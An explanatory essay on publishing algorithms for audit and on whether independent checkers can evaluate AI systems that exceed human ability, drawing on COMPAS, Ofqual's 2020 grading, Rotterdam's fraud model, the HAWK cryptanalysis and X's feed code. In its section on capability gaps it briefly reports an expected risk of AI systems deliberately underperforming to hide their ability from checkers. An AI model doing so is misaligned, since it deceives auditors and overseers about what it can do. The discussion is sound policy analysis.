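# Publishing algorithms for audit, and whether independent authorities can check systems that exceed human ability

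## What it means to publish an algorithm and to audit one

An algorithm is a procedure that a computer follows to turn inputs into outputs. Governments and companies use algorithms to set benefit payments, screen job and mortgage applicants, rank search results and flag posts for removal. The people affected usually cannot see how the procedure works, and often the officials who supervise it cannot either. Two common proposals are to publish the algorithm, so that anyone with the skill can check it, and to audit it, which means having a competent examiner look at the system and report what they find. It is much easier to see how either would work for a procedure that a patient person can read than for modern AI.

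The word "algorithm" covers both cases. *Auditing algorithms* (2022), by the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), a group of four British regulators, applies it to any system that processes data automatically, from simple statistics to machine learning. The Dutch government's audit framework, which the German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* describes, is similarly broad. It covers both a decision tree, written by people, that sets the amount of a benefit payment and a neural network, trained on examples, that recognises faces in the photos on a suspect's phone.

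### Five rules and billions of weights

Here is an invented case from the simple end. A city council pays a housing benefit to any household that scores six points or more under five rules:

- Income below £1,500 a month: 3 points.
- Children under 16: 1 point each, up to 3.
- A disabled adult in the household: 2 points.
- Rent above 40% of income: 2 points.
- Savings above £10,000: minus 4 points.

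An applicant earns £1,400 a month, pays £630 in rent, has £2,000 in savings and lives with two children, aged four and nine. The income adds 3 points and the children add 2. No adult in the household is disabled, so the third rule adds nothing. The rent is 45% of income, which adds 2, and the savings are too small to reduce the score. The total is 7, so the council pays.

The applicant can do this sum by hand and work out what would change the result. If a raise of £100 a month brings the income to exactly £1,500, it is no longer below the line, and the applicant loses 3 points. The rent, now 42% of income, still counts, but the total drops to 4 and the benefit stops. Whether a £100 raise should end a family's housing benefit is a question of policy, but anyone who reads the rules can spot the problem and complain about it. A checker can also go through every combination of results. The rule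 about children has four possible results and each of the other rules has two, which makes 2 × 4 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 64 combinations, few enough to fit on a sheet of paper.

A language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, is also an algorithm, but nobody wrote its rules. A computer learned its behaviour from data and stored the result in numbers called weights. Training starts with roughly random weights. The training program gives the model a stretch of text, compares the model's prediction of the next word with the actual next word, and adjusts the weights to make the next prediction slightly better. It repeats this an enormous number of times. To use the finished model, a computer converts the user's text into lists of numbers, multiplies and adds them with the weights through many layers, and produces a score for every word that could come next.

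All of this is arithmetic, and in principle a person could follow it. In practice, someone who read one weight per second without sleeping would need almost 32 years for each billion, and large models have many billions. Reading them would not help much anyway, because no single weight corresponds to a rule like "rent above 40% of income". A checker also cannot list every possible input, since a vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about 10^47 ten-word inputs. The DRCF says of machine learning in general that knowing the output in every circumstance would require testing every possible input, so some risk of surprise always remains.

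A system's developer is the company or body that builds it, so the council is the developer of its score and an AI company is the developer of its model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) also counts companies that substantially extend someone else's model, for instance by training it further, but not those that only build it into a product.

Much of the current argument concerns frontier models, meaning general-purpose models at or near the limit of current ability. Where exactly the frontier begins depends on the yardstick. Brundage and colleagues include any system no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of tests. Under the State of California's *SB 53* (2025), a law on the risks of advanced AI, a frontier model is a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, later fine-tuning included. These definitions can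 come apart. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took fewer operations than that, including some that advanced the frontier. A model like that is at the frontier by ability but not by statute, and the Californian duties to publish may not reach it. (From January 2027 a state department must review the definition every year.)

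### What a developer can release, and to whom

For the benefit score, "publish the algorithm" is a clear request. For a language model it is not, because the thing comes in pieces.

| What a developer can release | For the five-rule score | For a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | The five rules, which are the whole algorithm | The programs that train and run the model, of little use without the weights |
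| Weights | None: people chose the points | The learned numbers; with these and the code, anyone with enough hardware can run the model |
| Training data | None | The text and other material that shaped the weights |
| Documentation | The council's reasons for the rules | Accounts of the design, the training and the safety procedures |
| Test results | Trial runs on past applications | Results from tests of ability and safety, ideally with the methods and the raw outputs |

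The table is far from complete. Brundage and colleagues list about three dozen kinds of material that a company could open to an auditor, including system logs, records of computing use, board minutes and versions of the model with most safety measures removed. Some of these, such as interviews with staff or a seat in a meeting, could not be published on a website.

A developer can release each of the five kinds of material to everyone, to vetted researchers, to a regulator, or to an auditor it has hired. That makes twenty pairings of material and audience, and a release can include almost any set of them, though material released to everyone also reaches the other three audiences.

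Real arrangements mix public, confidential and withheld information. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights but may keep the training data private. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish their safety framework and, with each new frontier model, summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. They send summaries of the risks from using models inside the company confidentially to a state emergency office, and those summaries are exempt from the state's public records law. Developers may also redact what they publish, for example to protect trade secrets or public safety, as long as they describe and justify the redactions where they can and keep the original for five years. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came from a more private arrangement. METR, an outside evaluator, saw internal evidence,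 and Anthropic then redacted most of what METR had found most informative.

"The company has made its algorithm public" can mean that it released code without weights, weights without data, or test results with no means of repeating the tests. The word "transparency" is equally ambiguous. Brundage and colleagues use it only for disclosure to the public, and note that others use it for private disclosure to a regulator, as in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Anyone who demands publication has to specify what should be released and to whom, or the developer will decide.

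### What counts as an audit

An audit is a systematic examination of a system or organisation against stated claims or standards, ending in a reported conclusion. The DRCF uses the word more broadly, for any assessment of an algorithmic system, whether by the company's own staff or by a regulator. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) makes independence part of the definition. The German Marshall Fund sees no settled meaning, since a law that calls for an "audit" may mean a form that the company fills in about itself or a rigorous review by outsiders with access to the data.

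The part of the definition that matters most is the standard. According to the DRCF, an audit without commonly agreed standards can offer advice but not assurance. It also matters whose standard it is. The German Marshall Fund uses "assessment" for a weaker kind of review, which compares a firm with its own goals, and gives the example of a privacy assessment that Google submitted to the US Federal Trade Commission. The assessment suggested perfect compliance, although courts had ruled against several of Google's services in the same period, in cases suggesting that the company had broken federal wiretapping laws. (Brundage and colleagues use "assessment" differently, for any examination whatever. The vocabulary of this field is a bit of a mess.)

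The benefit score shows how an audit differs from an evaluation, certification and an impact assessment. An evaluation measures something without judging whether the result is acceptable. For example, someone might run 10,000 old applications through the score and find that it refuses 4% of the families whom the law entitles to the benefit. An auditor compares that figure and other evidence with what the law requires, then reports whether the council complies. In certification, an approved body goes further and vouches that the system meets a standard, so that others can rely on the certificate without repeating the work. The DRCF warns that this confidence may not last, since developers retrain some models weekly or even daily and the old measurements may not hold for the new version. An impact assessment mostly concerns future effects. Before adopting the score, the council asks who could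 lose out, such as a pensioner with £11,000 put aside for a funeral. Organisations often do these assessments themselves, and a later audit can check whether they did them properly.

The definition of an audit doesn't require publication, or even an explanation of how the system works. Verma and colleagues separate three properties that are often confused. A system is transparent if information about it is available, explainable if people can understand how it reaches its decisions, and auditable if someone independent can examine it systematically against a standard. Transparency and explainability make an audit easier, but on their account a system can be auditable without being inherently transparent or explainable. How far that holds for a very capable model is disputable.

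Audits also differ in who does them. In a first-party audit, the developer examines its own system. When the team that built the product examines it, Diakopoulos (2026), in *Auditing AI Behavior*, prefers to call this an "evaluation" or an "assurance" exercise. In a second-party audit, the examiner has a direct business relationship with the developer. For example, a customer might inspect a system before buying it. A third-party auditor neither built nor uses the system and does not belong to the developer.

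An audit by an outsider whom the developer pays is hard to classify. In 2018 Facebook commissioned a civil rights audit from Laura Murphy, a former official of the American Civil Liberties Union, and Megan Cacace, a partner at Relman Colfax. The German Marshall Fund uses this audit to illustrate the limits of self-audits and second-party audits, but accepts that the auditors showed the necessary independence. Their 2020 report called the company's approach "too reactive and piecemeal". Facebook replied that it would adopt more of the proposals but not all of them, and nothing obliged it to adopt the rest. An audit's value therefore depends partly on who pays for it, who may publish the findings and who must act on them, as well as on how the audit is classified.

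Finally, audits differ in how much of the system the auditor can access. With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs to a system and see its outputs. Britain's Advertising Standards Authority worked from the outside when it created digital avatars to find out whether children were seeing gambling adverts online. With white-box access, an auditor can inspect and run the system's internals, including its weights. There are also intermediate levels of access, and each limits what an auditor can conclude.

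### Three ways to be beyond a checker

People often say that AI systems are becoming too advanced for anyone to check. This can mean at least three things, which call for different responses.

A system may act too fast or too often for people to review everything it does. Even the five-rule score can process a million applications overnight, more than any office could recheck by morning. But a clerk can recheck any one of them, so auditors can learn a lot from a random sample. The problem is more serious for AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by themselves, because one bad action among thousands may cause the damage, and a sample can easily miss it. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposes to track its own ability to oversee and intervene in what agents do on its systems.

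A checker may be able to judge a system's results even when its internal workings are opaque. For example, a neural network might name the road signs in photographs. Nobody can trace how its weights lead to "no entry", but any driver can look at the photograph and tell whether the answer is right.

The third possibility is that the system has better judgement in the subject than the checker, which can happen even when the system is easy to inspect. Some older chess programs ran on rules and point values written by people, in code anyone could read. They still chose moves that their readers could not have found, and a weaker player who disagreed with a move was probably wrong. In such cases the checker may see everything, have unlimited time, and still not know whether the answer is good.

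This third thing is the capability gap, the amount by which a system's ability in a subject exceeds that of the people checking it. The gap depends on the subject and on who is checking. A model may know more tax law than a regulator's staff but less than a specialist barrister, and the regulator can then close the gap by hiring the barrister. Hiring can't close the gap once a system is better than every available specialist. The benefit score has no capability gap, since an experienced caseworker understands far more about hardship than the score's five rules capture.

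Frontier models can be beyond their checkers in all three ways at once, and the three make each other worse. Brundage and colleagues expect systems in which several models work together on problems whose solutions are hard to understand, even for someone who can read the models' written reasoning. A checker can then learn less from the final answer about how the system produced it and where it might fail. They also expect a growing risk that systems will deliberately perform below their ability, which would lead a checker to misjudge how large the gap is.

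What does publishing an algorithm achieve, when the algorithm may be five rules or many billions of numbers? And can an independent body check a system that does the task better than the body's staff?

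## The argument for making algorithms public

The usual case for publishing algorithms that decide important matters has four premises:

1. People have a right to reasons that they can contest.
2. The people who build a system are poor judges of its errors.
3. Outsiders find errors when they can look.
4. Disclosure does less harm than secrecy.

The legal scholar Danielle Citron gave the best-known statement of the right to be given reasons for a decision in *Technological Due Process* (2008). An American agency that cuts off someone's benefits generally has to explain why and let the person respond. Citron argued that software was eroding both duties, because programmers who translated policy into code often changed the policy without anyone noticing. In Colorado, they had put more than 900 incorrect rules into the state's benefits system. Citron wanted agencies to release their source code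 so that outsiders could catch such mistakes. In *The Black Box Society* (2015), Frank Pasquale, also a legal scholar, turned to private companies, which were gathering more and more information about people even though those people could find out almost nothing about the companies. The companies score people's credit and reputation by methods that the law protects as trade secrets.

The premises support different amounts of disclosure. If people have a right to reasons, the council must explain its housing score to the applicant, but not necessarily to anyone else. If builders miss errors that outsiders would catch, some competent outsider should examine the system, perhaps in private. Publishing the system makes sense only if disclosure also does less harm than secrecy, and most of the disagreement is about whether it does.

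### Reasons that a person can contest

Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Prosecutors believed he had also driven the car in a drive-by shooting, which he denied. The judge's sentencing papers included scores from COMPAS, a Northpointe program that estimates how likely people are to commit another crime. Loomis scored high on all three of its scales. The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's record under supervision and the risk scores, and sentenced him to a total of six years in prison and five under supervision.

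Northpointe treats the weighting of the factors as a trade secret, so Loomis could not find out how the program calculated his scores. He argued on appeal that this violated his right to a sentence based on accurate information. The Wisconsin Supreme Court disagreed. Justice Ann Walsh Bradley (2016), writing for the court in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis*, pointed out that Loomis could still check the 21 questions and answers listed in the report, such as the one that gave his number of past arrests as 12. He could also argue that other evidence showed the scores were wrong.

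That covers only part of what a defendant might want to contest. Suppose the true number of arrests had been 10. Loomis could have had the figure corrected, but he could not have known whether the correction should lower his score by two points or not at all. He also could not argue that the program gave arrests too much weight, since he did not know what weight it gave them. An applicant for the five-rule housing benefit can work out the effect of a correction and dispute the weights. The judge could not have known how COMPAS weighed arrests either. David Thompson, an expert witness for Loomis, testified that courts did not even know whether COMPAS was comparing a defendant with people in Wisconsin, New York or California.

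The court's answer was to limit what judges may do with the score. They may consider it, but it may not decide whether an offender can safely live in the community. Reports must also carry warnings, among them that the weighting is secret, that nobody has yet validated the program on Wisconsin's population, and that some studies have asked whether it rates too many minority offenders as high risk. Citron, in *(Un)Fairness of Risk Scores in Criminal Sentencing*, written on the day of the ruling, called the system a "trade-secret protected black box". It is hard to see what a judge should do with such warnings. If a score may be biased by an unknown amount, should the judge discount it a little or ignore it? (Loomis's judge said that the sentence would have been the same without the score, which makes it hard to tell what the secrecy cost him.)

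In May 2016, seven weeks before the ruling, the American newsroom ProPublica published an examination of COMPAS that used none of the algorithm's code. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes the method. The reporters used a public records request to obtain the scores of all 18,610 people whom the sheriff's office in Broward County, Florida, had assessed in 2013 and 2014. They kept the people scored before trial, matched them with criminal records by name and birth date, and looked for new offences within two years. This left 7,214 people for the comparison of errors. COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10, and ProPublica counted scores of 5 or higher, which Northpointe labels medium or high, as predictions that the person would reoffend.

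| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Of those who did not reoffend, share rated higher risk | 805 of 1,795 (45%) | 349 of 1,488 (23%) |
| Of those who reoffended, share rated low risk | 532 of 1,901 (28%) | 461 of 966 (48%) |
| Of those rated higher risk, share who reoffended | 1,369 of 2,174 (63%) | 505 of 854 (59%) |

Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to get a higher-risk label. Northpointe's researchers replied later that year that the right test of fairness was whether a higher-risk score meant the same chance of reoffending whatever the defendant's race. The scores roughly met that test.

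Both sides' calculations were correct. In these data, 51% of the black defendants and 39% of the white defendants reoffended, and the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova proved in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017) that when the rates differ, an imperfect score cannot equalise all three rows of the table. For example, a score might catch 63% of the reoffenders in each group, with a higher-risk label that is right 61% of the time in each group. Among black defendants, it would catch about 1,198 reoffenders. Since those would be 61% of the people it flags, it would also flag about 766 people who do not reoffend, which is 43% of all who don't. Among white defendants, it would flag 609 reoffenders and 389 others, or 26% of those who don't reoffend. This score would pass Northpointe's test and still wrongly flag black defendants far more often. Reading the code would not have settled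 which kind of equality a court should want, because that is a moral question.

According to ProPublica's *Machine Bias*, Northpointe's scores come from 137 questions. The company told the reporters that the factors included education and employment, but would not share the calculations. Outcome records were enough to show that the errors fell unevenly, but without knowing the weight given to each answer, nobody outside the company could see which answers were driving the disparity or contest an individual score.

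### Errors that builders miss

In 2020, the government cancelled exams because of the pandemic, so Ofqual, the exam regulator for England, had to produce grades without them. The Education Secretary also directed Ofqual to keep the spread of grades close to that of earlier years, as Oldroyd told the UK's Covid-19 inquiry in *Corporate Statement of Jenny Oldroyd on behalf of the Department for Education* (2025). Ofqual asked teachers to predict each student's grade in every subject and to rank the students in each subject from best to worst.

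Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) describes the model that turned this into grades. The model started from the school's results in the subject over recent years. It adjusted them if the 2020 students had done better or worse in earlier exams than their predecessors, which gave the share of students who should get each grade. Students then received those grades in the order their teachers had ranked them. In a class of ordinary size, the grades that the teachers had predicted made no difference. In one of Ofqual's illustrations, 4 of a school's 89 students had failed the subject over three years. If 25 similar students took it in 2020, the model would predict about one failure. The student ranked last would fail, even if all 25 had been doing passing work.

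Ofqual had good reason to adjust the teachers' grades. In A levels, the exams that decide most university places, the teachers' predictions would have raised the share of top grades from 7.7% to 13.9% in a single year, and some schools with normal past results had predicted nothing below an A. Ofqual tested 11 versions of the model on results from 2019. It also looked for ill effects on groups defined by sex, ethnicity, deprivation and special needs, and found no evidence of bias.

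The accuracy figures are less reassuring when examined closely. In 51 of 55 A-level subjects, excluding small classes, more than 90% of predictions came within one grade of the student's real result. But a student who needs an A could lose a university place if the prediction is one grade too low. The figures also assumed that teachers had ranked every student correctly.

When the results came out on 13 August, 39% of A-level grades were lower than the teachers had predicted. Compared with 2019, the share of grades at A or above had risen by 4.7 percentage points at private schools but only 0.3 points at sixth-form and further education colleges. Class size is probably part of the reason. No statistical model can reliably predict grades for a handful of students, so in small classes Ofqual gave more weight to the teachers' generous predictions, and private schools tend to have more small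 classes. Ofqual had foreseen that small classes would do well. It accepted this because the alternative was to push larger classes down to compensate. Whether it had foreseen which schools would gain is less clear. In its defence, Ofqual's *Differences between CAGs and final grades by socio-economic group* (2020) reported that the adjustments were of similar size across social groups, and that at the top two grades better-off students lost more. (A CAG, or centre assessment grade, is the grade that the school submitted.)

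The public was not persuaded. On Monday 17 August, the government announced that students could have the grades based on their teachers' estimates, according to AOL's *Statistical models used to award exam results to be reviewed* (2020). Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020) records that, under the final rule, each student kept the higher of the two grades.

The Office for Statistics Regulation's review, *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence*, covered the similar grading models used across the United Kingdom. It credited the builders with honesty and accepted their finding that gaps between groups had not widened. But the builders had mostly checked aggregate results and left individual cases to the appeals process. The reviewers thought the builders should have examined cases where students' grades fell far below their teachers' predictions before releasing the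 results, because these cases would predictably cause concern.

The premise holds, but in a weaker form than its supporters usually state. Ofqual was neither careless nor dishonest. It tested for the errors it had in mind, which mostly concerned groups, and paid less attention to strong students at schools with weak past results. If it had published the full method in the spring, it might have noticed those students sooner. But publication would not have made up for the missing exams, and some of the teachers' grades that replaced the model's were surely too high.

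### What outsiders find

Until 2021, the Dutch city of Rotterdam used a machine-learning model to help choose which welfare recipients to investigate for fraud. The model ranked about 30,000 people a year using 315 pieces of information about each. Constantaras, Geiger and colleagues, reporters for Lighthouse Reports and WIRED, obtained the model itself and described it in *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023).

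Because they had the model, they could run it on invented people, which ProPublica could not do with COMPAS. They could change one characteristic of an invented recipient, keep everything else the same, and see how the score moved. Being a woman, having children and speaking poor Dutch all raised it. They also found that the model registered some caseworkers' comments only as present or absent, so praise and criticism had the same effect. Comparing scores with outcomes would be unlikely to reveal a flaw like that.

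The reporters could see from the model that women got higher scores, but they would have needed reliable records of what investigators found to tell whether women had broken the rules more often. Rotterdam's own Court of Audit had warned of possible bias in 2021, before the reporters did, and the city had already stopped using the model. Outsiders do find errors when they have access, but in this case an official auditor had done part of the work before the model became public.

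Publication helps to catch outsiders' errors too. ProPublica released its COMPAS data along with its conclusions. Three years later, *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) showed that the reporters had applied the two-year cutoff to people who did not reoffend but not to people who did. The mistake had inflated the reoffending rate from about 36% to 45%. It had little effect on the false positive rates, so the main finding still held.

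Cryptography has long relied on outside reviewers. In 1883 the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy captures the whole system, as long as the key stays secret. Cryptographers now call this Kerckhoffs's principle. An army can change a stolen key in a day but may need years to replace a stolen design, and a system that thousands of soldiers use will not stay secret anyway. If security does not depend on hiding the design, the designers can show it to every expert willing to attack it.

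The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) chooses its encryption standards in roughly this way: designers submit schemes, NIST publishes them, and researchers try to break them. One candidate, SIKE, got far into an earlier competition before researchers broke it in an hour on a laptop. HAWK, a candidate in a later competition, was a digital signature scheme, which lets a recipient check that a message is genuine. Its designers meant it to withstand quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* reported that a company researcher, working with the AI model Claude Mythos Preview, had found a weakness that effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys. The researcher was not an expert in this branch of cryptography, and the work took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000.

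Doubling the size of the keys would restore the lost security, but HAWK's main attraction was its efficiency. According to Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026), the designers withdrew it from the competition. This supports publication. Because the design was public, people with no connection to the designers were able to find a serious flaw before anyone depended on the scheme.

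The attack on HAWK is a less comfortable result for human reviewers. Léo Ducas, one of HAWK's designers, told Leiden University that three or four earlier attacks had come very close, and that a human researcher reached similar results later the same week. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a cryptographer's assessment, says the attack needed no fundamentally new mathematics, just a more thorough use of tools that everyone in the field already had. The reviewers may have lacked time more than insight. The absence of known flaws is only as reassuring as the effort that went into looking for them, and while a candidate for a US standard attracts some of the best cryptographers in the world, a city's fraud model may attract no reviewers.

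Cryptography is also unusually well suited to outside review because reviewers agree on what counts as a failure, whereas people could agree on every number about COMPAS and still disagree about whether the score had failed. Anyone can confirm the HAWK result by running the attack on a weakened version that the designers provided as a challenge. Results that nobody can run take much longer to check. Anthropic also announced one of these on the same day, about a simplified form of a common cipher. The model took a week to find it, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that it was right.

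### Whether disclosure does more harm than secrecy

One objection is that people will game a published algorithm. Kerckhoffs's principle does not answer this objection, because it relies on a key that stays secret while the design is public, and in a fraud model the criteria themselves are the secret. How much this matters depends on whether people can change what the algorithm measures without changing what the measurement is supposed to indicate. Loomis could not undo his arrests by learning that they counted against him. But under the housing score, a pensioner with £11,000 in savings could lend £1,500 to a cousin until the assessment was over. An authority can reduce the problem by checking some cases at random as well, since nobody can prepare for those checks by studying the rules.

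The risk of publishing an algorithm sometimes also passes with time. The Office for Statistics Regulation says regulators did not publish their grading methods in advance partly because they feared influencing teachers' predictions. But teachers in England had submitted their grades by the end of June, and Ofqual did not publish its method until mid-August, so for most of the summer there were no predictions left to influence. Ofqual also told Schools Week (*Ofqual predicts slightly better results this year*) that some students might work out their results early, or worry needlessly after miscalculating them. These drawbacks seem small compared with the chance to hear about problems before results day.

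Trade secrets raise a different problem. Joshua New and Daniel Castro of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, argued in *How Policymakers Can Foster Algorithmic Accountability* (2018) that compulsory disclosure would let competitors copy a company's work and so discourage investment. They would rather make whoever operates an algorithm responsible for checking that it works as intended and correcting any harm it does. Much of this is persuasive, since ProPublica's study shows how much one can learn from outcomes alone, and a company that answers for its results has a reason to look for its own errors. The argument is weakest when the state is the customer, because a defendant like Loomis cannot choose a court with a more open supplier. A government can make disclosure a condition of the contract. If some suppliers then refuse to bid or charge more, it can weigh that against the defendant's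 interest in seeing the formula.

Privacy is mainly a reason to withhold data, and for a simple score the rules can be public while the applicants' files stay closed. In practice, though, it is easy to release personal data by accident. Rotterdam refused to give the reporters its training data, but they found records of more than 12,000 people, without names, in the underlying code of charts the city had released. Checking an algorithm by its outcomes also exposes personal data. ProPublica needed names, birth dates and criminal histories, which it could get only because Florida has strong open-records laws. Publishing a trained model can reveal personal data too, because its weights can retain pieces of the data it was trained on.

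The security objection is the strongest, at least for frontier models. HAWK was not yet in use, so publishing its weakness endangered nobody, but Anthropic still told the designers in June, a month or so before the public. The company also asked what researchers should do if a model finds a flaw in a system that people already rely on. Publishing such a flaw immediately would help attackers, but a delay of weeks or months usually gives enough time to repair it. Delay does not solve the problem of publishing a dangerous model's weights. Anyone who downloads them gains the model's abilities and can train away its safety measures, and the developer cannot take the weights back. This is a good reason to withhold some weights, but a much weaker reason to withhold safety procedures or test results.

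A final objection is that disclosure may inform nobody. Microsoft argued in a 2017 policy submission that releasing an algorithm's code would mean little to most of the people it affects, and New and Castro raised a similar doubt about complex systems. Ofqual's report on its grading model, released on the morning of the results, runs to more than 300 pages, and few students who had just lost a university place probably reached the section on predictive accuracy. But people can benefit from disclosures they don't read, as most do when analysts and journalists read company accounts. The objection is stronger when even an expert would learn little, as is often true of a trained model's code.

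### Showing the system to qualified reviewers only

Many of these objections are to public disclosure, so an obvious compromise is to show the algorithm to only a few people. Pasquale calls this "qualified transparency". A court or regulator chooses competent reviewers, who promise confidentiality, examine the code and data, and report their conclusions. Competitors and people trying to cheat the system learn nothing useful, and the reviewers can understand the material. American courts have sometimes ordered the makers of DNA-analysis software to show their code to a defendant's experts on similar terms. That arrangement also respects the right to reasons, because the experts work for the defendant. A defendant like Loomis would still have nothing to contest if the reviewers answered only to a regulator.

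Under the compromise, the public has to trust the reviewers instead of the builder, so it matters who chooses them and what they may say. Ofqual had a panel of outside experts, and Oldroyd told the inquiry that the panel reassured the education department. The Royal Statistical Society had offered Ofqual help from its members, but Ofqual wanted them to sign a confidentiality agreement first. In May 2020 the society asked about the terms and whether minutes would put any dissent on the public record. It got a reply 51 days later that, in its view, did not answer the questions.

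The two sides later disagreed in public about what the agreement would have prevented. In a letter to the society, Ofqual (2020) said the agreement "does not preclude anyone from commenting on the model" and covered only confidential information shared within the group. The society's president and vice-president, Ashby and Witherspoon (2020), replied that members could have discussed whatever Ofqual chose to publish, but not how it had chosen the model. On their reading, a reviewer would have been barred for five years from revealing who had set the limit on grade inflation or saying whether that limit suited the task.

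## What published code does and does not show

*Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) argues that source code is not sufficient for accountability, because an expert can read all of it and still not know how the system will behave, or whether anyone used that code to make the decision in dispute. Publication and confidential review both assume that competent people can tell what a system does from its code, and on this argument they often cannot. The paper adds that source code is not always necessary either, because an organisation can use cryptography to prove some facts about a procedure it keeps secret.

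The code used to train a model does not contain the rule the model learns. If Rotterdam had published only the code that trained its fraud model, nobody could have found out from it that being a woman raised a person's score.

Published code may also differ from the code in use. A council could publish its five housing rules and run a version with a sixth. An applicant might catch the difference by redoing the calculation, but that check fails when a procedure involves chance. Suppose the council gives out ten flats by lottery and publishes the program that draws the names. An official can rerun the program until a relative wins, and every run will follow the published code. The program's log might record the extra runs, but someone with access to the log can rewrite it.

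Reading code is also a weak way to predict what a program will do. Heartbleed, a security flaw that put most internet users at risk, came from a common programming mistake. Anyone could read the code, and volunteers had reviewed it, yet Kroll and colleagues note that the mistake went undetected for two years. The best commercial tools for finding such mistakes missed it too. Openness did help, since outsiders eventually found Heartbleed, but two years is a long time to wait if a program decides who gets a benefit.

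### What Rice's theorem rules out

Part of the difficulty is mathematical, and more skilled readers of the code could not remove it. In the 1930s Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program and every input, whether that program will eventually finish or run forever. In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended the result to every nontrivial property of a program's behaviour. Such a property depends only on what a program does with its inputs, not on how it is written, and some programs have it while others do not. For example, no program can determine, for every program, whether it pays a benefit to at least one household.

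Imagine that an inspector has a perfect checker, which takes any program and always answers correctly whether it would ever pay anyone. The inspector gives it this program:

1. Go through the even numbers from 4 upwards, and look for two prime numbers that add up to each.
2. On reaching an even number with no such pair, stop searching.
3. Pay every household that applies.

A program could search for an even number from 4 upwards that is not the sum of two primes, and pay people only if it finds one. To determine whether the program ever pays anyone, a perfect checker would have to settle whether such a number exists, a question from 1742 that mathematicians failed to answer for centuries. The inspector could also replace the search with any other program, and the checker would then determine whether that program ever finishes. Turing proved that no method can do this for every program, so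 a perfect checker cannot exist. A similar construction works for any other nontrivial property of a program's behaviour.

The theorem rules out a single method that always gives the right answer for every program. A method can still answer for many programs and give up on the rest. Someone can also prove a property of one particular program, as a checker can do for the housing score by going through its 64 combinations. Programmers can make such proofs much easier by designing for them. Some programming languages make the Heartbleed mistake impossible, and researchers have proved that the core of an entire operating system matches its specification. The specification itself can still be bad, and such a proof would not reveal that.

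People sometimes cite Rice's theorem as the reason nobody can verify an AI model, but it is the wrong reason. When a language model scores the possible next words, the calculation always finishes, and the model accepts text only up to a fixed length. There are finitely many inputs, so in principle a checker could try them all. The obstacle is that there are far too many, and that nobody can write an exact specification for "gives honest advice". (An agent that writes and runs programs of its own is closer to the case Rice had in mind.)

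### Twitter's code, and X's

Twitter published much of the code behind its "For You" feed on 31 March 2023, and has published several more versions since it became X. The 2023 system collected about 1,500 posts for each request and used trained models to predict how likely the user was to like, repost or reply to each one. It multiplied each probability by a weight and added up the results. These ranking weights are a few settings that engineers choose, unlike the learned weights inside a model. A like had a weight of 0.5, a repost 1, and a reply 13.5. If a post had a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply, the like added 0.05 points to its score and the reply added 0.135, even though the reply was less likely.

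This formula was probably the most useful part of the release, but it was not in the code. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan explained that engineers adjust the weights often, so Twitter stored them separately from the code and had to publish them separately. The trained models and the data were missing, which he considered unavoidable because releasing them would violate users' privacy. Without them, outsiders could not run the system to find out why a particular post had reached a particular person.

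Outsiders still learned from the code that Twitter multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by two to four, although Narayanan warned that this did not mean two to four times the audience. Solomon Messing's *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, published by NYU's CSMaP, a centre that studies social media and politics, used the code to refute a rumour that Twitter was pushing down posts about Ukraine. Several reports, including Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026), wrongly equated a reply with 27 reposts. At the published weights, a reply was worth 27 likes, or 13.5 reposts.

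*A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) is the most careful reading of X's published code so far. It covers the September 2025 version, which has about 615,000 lines. Bekavac and Mayer traced each decision in the finished feed back to either its source or a dead end, meaning a model, service, list or setting that the running code needs but the release does not contain. They found 13 dead ends.

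One of their examples is a reply by a paying subscriber, scored for someone who does not follow that person. A model outside the release predicts 15 kinds of engagement. The code combines these predictions using 30 ranking weights, all set to zero in the release as placeholders that X overrides when the system runs. The code then multiplies the score by 0.75 because the viewer does not follow the author, and by 0.75 again because the post is a reply, which leaves about 56% of it. So a reader can work out the size of the final reduction, if X has kept the default values, but not the score it applies to.

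Bekavac and Mayer also had to separate live code from dead code. X had left parts of the 2023 system in place, including 36 references to settings that looked like further dead ends but belonged to code the new feed never calls. The old boost for subscribers was either gone or in code that no longer ran. Subscriber status had instead become an input to the ranking model, where it may raise a post's rank, lower it or have no effect.

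The release was most valuable as a guide to what to ask for. The code has a place for a label from X's language model, Grok, that marks a post as politically left, right or neutral. A programmer wrote in a comment that the label is only for metrics, and nothing in the release uses it for ranking. But if X turns on a certain setting, the system records how many posts of each kind it served to each user. Few outsiders would have thought to ask about such records, but a regulator can now ask whether the setting is on and who uses the data.

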